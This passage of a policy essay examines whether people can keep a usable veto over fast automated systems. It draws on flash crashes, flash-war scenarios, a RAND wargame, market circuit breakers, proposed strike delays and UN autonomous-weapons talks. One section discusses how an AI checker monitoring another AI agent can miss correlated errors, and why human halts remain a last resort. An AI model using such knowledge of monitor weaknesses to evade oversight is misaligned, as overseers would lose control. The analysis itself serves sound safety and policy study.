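On the timing condition, staff noticed the problem soon after the market opened but took far too long to understand it. They could have disconnected the system first and investigated the fault afterwards. Because the system traded so quickly, the delay cost an average of about $10 million a minute. According to the SEC, without proper controls the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

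### The argument for a flash war

Scharre compares markets with battlefields because in both, fast systems compete against rivals in a complex environment that nobody controls. He often has in mind a tense peacetime standoff. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan announced that it would shoot down drones that entered its territory, and China replied that it would consider this an act of war and strike back. People made these threats and could back down from them. If both governments had programmed the same rules into patrolling machines, one stray drone could have triggered both the shootdown and the retaliation.

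Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, told Scharre that she worried less about an isolated weapon than about "networks of systems". She imagined autonomous patrols on both sides of the border between India and Pakistan, each with permission to escalate in self-defence and each linked to other systems. The links make this dangerous because they can bring in weapons that were nowhere near the incident, whereas a lone drone that fires by mistake soon runs out of ammunition or gets shot down.

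Escalation between machines doesn't require speed, as another of Scharre's examples shows. Two Amazon booksellers let programs set their prices for the same biology book. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and a few hours later the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. This raised both prices by about 27 per cent a day, until the book cost more than $23 million.

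The sellers had hours between steps and could have intervened if they had been watching. Prices rose because the two factors multiplied to more than one. Armed forces would escalate in the same way if each answered an attack with a larger one, and the fighting would die down if each answered with a smaller one. Speed affects whether people can step in before the damage is serious.

In December 2025 Scharre repeated the warning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, but he expected the change to take decades. He foresaw more drones and perhaps isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, and small swarms over 15 to 20 years. He thought large-scale fighting might begin to outpace human control only after 30 or 40 years, a prospect that some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity". The drone attack near Bakhmut suggests that isolated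 uses had begun before he spoke. The later dates are guesses about what armies will buy and how they will fight, which he thinks will depend on what works in combat.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called automated trading a "great analogy" for military automation. But he told Scharre that he wasn't worried about a flash war, because even a hypersonic weapon takes 20 minutes to cover 700 miles. Thousands of trades can take place in a market before such a weapon has left its own country. Scharre's later estimates are consistent with this objection. He told 80,000 Hours that an exchange of missiles might take several hours, and a ground invasion at least days.

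Tousley's point is strong for long-range weapons but weaker for forces that are already close together. A missile flying at, say, 300 metres per second crosses three kilometres in 10 seconds. Two ships at that distance could fire six salvoes between them in a minute, each in reply to the last. Roff's border patrols would be in a similar position. But ships that fight like this soon sink or run out of missiles, so the clash would become a war only if more distant forces joined in. Leaders would then have some time to intervene, if they could still communicate and had not authorised machines to launch those forces too.

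Another difference is that a market has an operator who can halt it. Every E-mini trade passed through one exchange, so the five-second halt applied to everyone at once. Enemies have no shared operator who could stop both sides. "There's no 'time out' in the military," Tousley said, and Scharre makes the same point in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). One side could switch off its own weapons, but it would risk destruction if the other side kept firing.

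The harm from a flash war would also be worse and harder to reverse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that the market recovered quickly in 2010, whereas a flash war could be catastrophic, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that market crashes affect only money. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades, but deaths are irreversible. Very low share prices also give investors a reason to buy, which helps the market recover, whereas killings give the other side a reason to retaliate.

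But governments usually have strong reasons to avoid war. Pakistan, Israel, Syria and Turkey have all shot down foreign drones without starting a wider conflict. Scharre thinks this may be because nobody disputed whose airspace the drones had entered, which would not be true over the Senkakus.

### Cyberspace and electronic warfare

Tousley made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where nothing has to fly to its target and a bad event can happen in milliseconds. Scharre, who agrees about cyberspace, told 80,000 Hours that attackers and defenders there would have to hand control to machines much sooner than armies would, and that Russian cyberattacks had taken down some Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. General Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency, wanted people out of the loop. He told the US Senate in 2015 that fixing weaknesses by hand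 across the Pentagon's 15,000 separate networks took months.

Cyberweapons can escape human control for reasons other than speed. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged industrial equipment, probably at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. Its target was cut off from the internet, so it had to work alone, and its makers could not have vetoed its actions there however slowly it moved. It spread to more than 100,000 computers but did nothing on those without the equipment it targeted. Stuxnet was a one-sided attack, whereas a flash war needs machines on both sides that retaliate.

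### What happened in RAND's wargame

The most direct test of the idea so far is a wargame that RAND, an American research institute, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future East Asia where China was dominant and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question was whether conflicts can escalate at machine speed if countries make decisions that fast.

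An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the moves. On the advice of an AI system, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. The blockade failed, so China turned to submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States began hunting the submarines, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. Wong said it was "a different game after that". China launched a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew.

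RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans saw no point in the blockade, and China may have thought that attacking unmanned craft carried little risk. The Japanese and American players then chose to sink a manned submarine. More time might not have changed any of these decisions.

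Players also used autonomy to send signals. During an exercise near the Senkakus, for example, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully automatic to show resolve. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

RAND judged escalation most likely when machines made the decisions and people were at risk, and least likely when people made the decisions and machines were at risk. Japan and the United States mostly followed the second approach, but it left them reacting to China's moves.

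RAND calls the study exploratory. A single game can show that a path to war is possible, but not how likely it is. Without a slower version for comparison, it also can't show how much speed contributed. Later games have not settled this. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions flash wars as a risk, but its crisis games in early 2023 tested the effect of uncertainty about a rival's AI rather than speed. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran another game, about collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. Its players wanted Washington to lead in writing safety rules, even without China's agreement, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

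### Could automation give leaders more time?

Machine speed could also cause escalation by frightening people. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Scharre co-wrote, argues that a country facing a faster enemy may fear a quick defeat and escalate to nuclear weapons sooner. Leaders would still make that decision, and no machine would need to malfunction.

The same paper acknowledges that autonomous systems might instead buy time and make nuclear escalation less likely. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, for example, that better detection could warn leaders of an attack earlier, giving them more time to intervene, and that faster analysis could help them understand the warning sooner. He also suggested training an AI system to argue that an alarm is false, for instance because someone might have loaded a training tape by mistake or the "attack" might be a research rocket.

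Petrov could have used such a system in 1983, but he would have had to judge how far to trust it. Scharre opposes asking AI to estimate the probability of an attack, because there is no real data on surprise nuclear attacks to test the estimate against. Leaders also might not spend the extra minutes thinking, and a military under pressure might use them to strike sooner.

The value of those minutes depends on whether a country has to respond at once. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists speed as one of several risks, but argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government with missiles hidden in submarines can wait to find out whether a warning is real. One that expects to lose its missiles in their silos may have only minutes to decide, even if every computer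 works perfectly.

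## Can circuit breakers and deliberate delay keep a veto usable?

Circuit breakers and deliberate delay can keep a veto usable where waiting does little harm, as in a stock market or before many planned strikes. In missile defence, waiting can mean losing a ship. Stock exchanges have used automatic halts the longest, with mixed results.

### How market breakers work

American exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under rules used since 2013, every exchange stops trading shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13 per cent. Trading ends for the day if the index falls 20 per cent. The two shorter halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. because trading normally ends at 4 p.m.

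Each share also has a price band, based on its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either side of that average for most of the day, and exchanges must prevent trades outside it. If the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A band like this would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture in 2010.

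These breakers trip automatically when a price crosses a threshold that people chose long before, whether the cause is a faulty program or bad news. In the timing condition, they increase *W* to 5 or 15 minutes, but traders and exchange staff still have to work out what is happening and what to do.

### Three tests of the breakers

On 24 August 2015, amid fears about China's economy, the S&P 500 fell about 5 per cent soon after the market opened. That was too little for a market-wide halt, but the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, whose prices normally follow the shares they hold because firms trade whenever the two drift apart. With some of those shares paused or not yet open, the firms could not tell what a fund was worth, and many held back. Some funds lost a fifth of their price or more within minutes, then paused, reopened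 and paused again. Pausing one part of a connected system can deprive people elsewhere of the information they need.

The market-wide breaker worked better in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. It halted trading on four days, each time at the 7 per cent level. On 16 March it took effect within about a second of the opening, and the index still finished the day 12 per cent down. Investors had a real reason to sell, so the halts should not have been expected to stop prices falling. But trading resumed in good order each time, and the index never fell far enough to trigger the next halt, at 13 per cent.

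China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016 it halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. Prices hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market shut less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. The two limits were so close together that investors still holding shares after the first halt expected to be locked in by the second. The 15-minute pause therefore gave each of them a good reason to sell faster, and regulators called the resulting rush a "magnet effect".

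A military circuit breaker would face opponents who want to exploit it. If a rival knew that a ship's guns froze after 20 shots, it could send 20 cheap decoys and then attack. Keeping the limit secret would prevent this, but a secret limit can't reassure the rival that the shooting will stop.

### What could stand in for a referee?

Nobody can halt all sides on a battlefield at once or reverse what they have done, as an exchange can by stopping trading and cancelling trades. Rivals can at least talk, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American planes were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting. Such a message can keep a local clash from spreading, but it takes minutes at best and someone has to answer. In February 2023, after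 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Rules agreed in advance don't depend on anyone picking up the telephone. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing vessels. Dangerous encounters continued, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

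The 1972 agreement governed behaviour that the other navy could see. That matters more for autonomous weapons, because a rival can't inspect their software, and even if it could, the owner could change the software minutes later. A rule about distance is easier to check, and it gives people more time to respond. If the ships in the earlier example stayed 30 kilometres apart instead of three, each missile would take 100 seconds to arrive instead of 10. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle is useful, but the agreement includes no way to check compliance and doesn't cover the smaller clashes that might start a flash war.

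One side can also limit its own machines without an agreement with its rival. Suppose it fires 10 shots by mistake, and the rival answers every shot with 1.5 (all figures here are illustrative). If the first side's machines return 0.6 shots for each one received, each round is 0.9 times the size of the last, and the exchange dies out after the first side has fired 100 shots and received 150. If they return only 0.2, the first side fires about 14 shots and receives about 21. So a one-sided limit has to be strict to do much good, and the side that adopts it has to accept more fire than it returns. Few commanders would do that in a war, though some might during a peacetime patrol, when the incoming shots could themselves be a mistake.

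### A five-second minimum

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the most specific proposal for deliberate delay in 2026. She wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the strike. Commanders could waive the rule for operational need, and it would not apply to defences against munitions already in flight, such as C-RAM and the active protection systems on tanks, where the munition's flight time limits how long a response can take. The services could require longer pauses where many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

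ARI takes the lower bound from the three-second threshold in the driving studies. For the upper bound, it cites combat research in which soldiers were much worse at identifying targets when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. But an operator who waits five seconds in front of a live screen still has current information, so the finding is weak evidence of how long a pause can safely last. ARI also argues that American forces already live with delays from slow data links, but operators spend those delays waiting for the information, so the delays don't help them think.

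The five-second lower bound is weak too. If an operator takes three seconds to become aware of the situation, only two remain to decide and act. If a system makes eight recommendations at once and the pauses run concurrently, the operator has about 0.6 seconds for each. The system would comply with the rule, but the operator would have little real chance to use the veto. A better rule would set the time per case and per supervisor, and specify whether the weapon fires or holds if nobody responds in time.

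The Patriot shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003 show a bigger problem. Both crews believed they were firing at missiles, so the exemption for inbound projectiles could have covered both engagements. The exemption depends on identifying the target correctly, which neither crew did. Officials could narrow it, for instance by requiring a second sensor to confirm the missile, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had no link to one.

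Even if the rule had applied, five more seconds looking at the same wrong symbol might not have changed the Tornado crew's decision. ARI says the crew had less than ten seconds and concedes that the case doesn't prove a five-second minimum would have saved the jet. The pause might have helped more in the F/A-18 case. The tactical director had not meant to fire, and a countdown after the order to ready the launchers would have revealed the misunderstanding. But the director also believed that the missile was real, and might have let the countdown finish.

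The main argument against any compulsory pause is that it gives the enemy an advantage in speed. ARI accepts that if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed, a five-second minimum "will be a disadvantage". The size of the disadvantage depends on the engagement. A missile at 900 metres per second covers 4.5 kilometres in five seconds, which is nearly a fifth of the 27 seconds the defenders had in the earlier worked example. Against a parked vehicle that a drone has been watching for ten minutes, five seconds hardly matters. The rule is therefore least harmful where operators usually have time already, and commanders would be most tempted to waive it in the fast engagements where the veto is weakest. It could still do some good in engagements between these extremes, by stopping designers from removing a short pause merely because the software no longer needs it.

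### Deciding before the system runs

Pre-authorised limits move the human decision to a time when nobody is in a hurry. Market circuit breakers work this way, as does the doctrine that Aegis crews write before a deployment. Devitt proposes a formal version, the "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide.

A group with command authority would first study the system through trials, exercises and simulation. Engineers would slow down millisecond-speed software in the simulator so the group could work through each decision and its probabilities. For a swarm, engineers would run many fast simulations with varied risks and show the group the results. The group would then issue a directive specifying which actions the system may take and who is responsible for them. After an incident, lawyers could compare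 what the machine did with what the directive allowed.

Devitt describes a method but leaves others to set the actual limits. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for the method to work, which matters because she holds people morally responsible only for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen. The medical comparison has weaknesses too, since a commander accepts risks on behalf of strangers, while a patient consents to risks to their own body. When a patient's situation differs from the one the document describes, doctors and relatives can ask what the patient would have wanted, but there is no time to consult anyone when a weapon acts in milliseconds.

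Limits on the number of shots, the hours of operation or the area need less foresight than limits on targets. A limit on targets works only if the machine recognises them and the people who set the limit anticipated what might be near them. In Zaporizhzhia, choosing propane tanks as the target did nothing to protect the people sheltering nearby. If a weapon can fire only four times, however, even a fault nobody imagined can cause at most four wrong shots. Knight Capital's $2 million limit would have capped its losses in the same way if any automatic control had enforced it. These simpler limits can also fail, for example when jamming gives a drone a false position, and four wrong shots may still kill hundreds of people.

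### Limits for AI software agents

Software agents raise the same problem in network defence, where an attack can spread before anyone reads the alarm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for how much autonomy to allow: the consequences of an action, whether it is reversible, how urgent it is, whether anyone can verify it, and how exposed it is to an adversary. One limit that fits these criteria is to let an agent take only reversible actions at machine speed. The agent could disconnect a suspect laptop from the network at once, because staff can reconnect it, but would need approval to erase the disk.

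This keeps much of the considerable benefit of speed. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced acceptable repairs for 68 per cent of those they found. But whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances. Disconnecting a laptop is harmless in most offices but may do harm in an operating theatre. Nobody can recall data once an agent has sent it to the wrong place. A thousand reversible actions in a minute can also cause an outage with permanent effects.

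Another AI system could check the agent's actions as fast as the agent takes them, but the two may make the same mistakes. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from older work on software reliability:

*P*(escape) = *E*[*b*] × *E*[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Here *b* is the chance that the first system makes an error on a given task, *t* is the chance that the checker misses it, and *E* is the average over all tasks. The covariance, Cov, is positive when both tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose each fails on 10 per cent of tasks. An error then goes uncaught on 1 per cent of tasks if their failures are unrelated, and on 10 per cent if they always fail on the same tasks. Models trained on similar data probably fall in between, although Ghanem notes that nobody has yet measured this across building, defending and testing together.

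A different kind of check, such as a fixed rule or a mathematical proof, can restore some independence. A human reviewer can too, but not if they read the machine's conclusion before forming their own view, which is one way automation bias arises. Ghanem would still let people halt the system as a last resort, since every internal check might be compromised. This power is more useful when the system's actions are reversible, because people can still undo some of the damage after a late halt.

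### Where binding rules stand

No treaty sets a minimum time for a person to stop an autonomous weapon, and the latest UN talks made little progress toward one. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on a treaty. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

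Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared in the last hours. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement".

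The conference received a report that a group of government experts had adopted by consensus on 4 September. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It would also have them ensure that people can deactivate weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons can destroy or disable themselves, but it gave no number of seconds. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that destroys itself after an hour would meet the second requirement even if nobody could stop it before then.

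The text then changed. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the two countries forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. In a United Nations transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute, and Russia said that states should choose their own forms of human control. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the experts, said that the report still requires control and human judgement, but he mentioned no minimum time. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, Türkiye said that these words create no new legal standard, don't require constant direct control and allow a weapon to act within limits that a person authorised beforehand.

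Existing law contains a kind of veto. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Neither the United States nor Türkiye has joined the protocol. On a literal reading, the duty also begins only once the mistake is apparent, so a weapon that finishes its attack before anyone could notice might never trigger it.

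Treaties can set exact time limits when governments want them to. In 1907 the Hague Convention on naval mines required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. The Convention now under discussion in Geneva already has a protocol requiring at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Both rules limit how long a weapon stays dangerous without supervision, but neither gives anyone time to stop a particular explosion.
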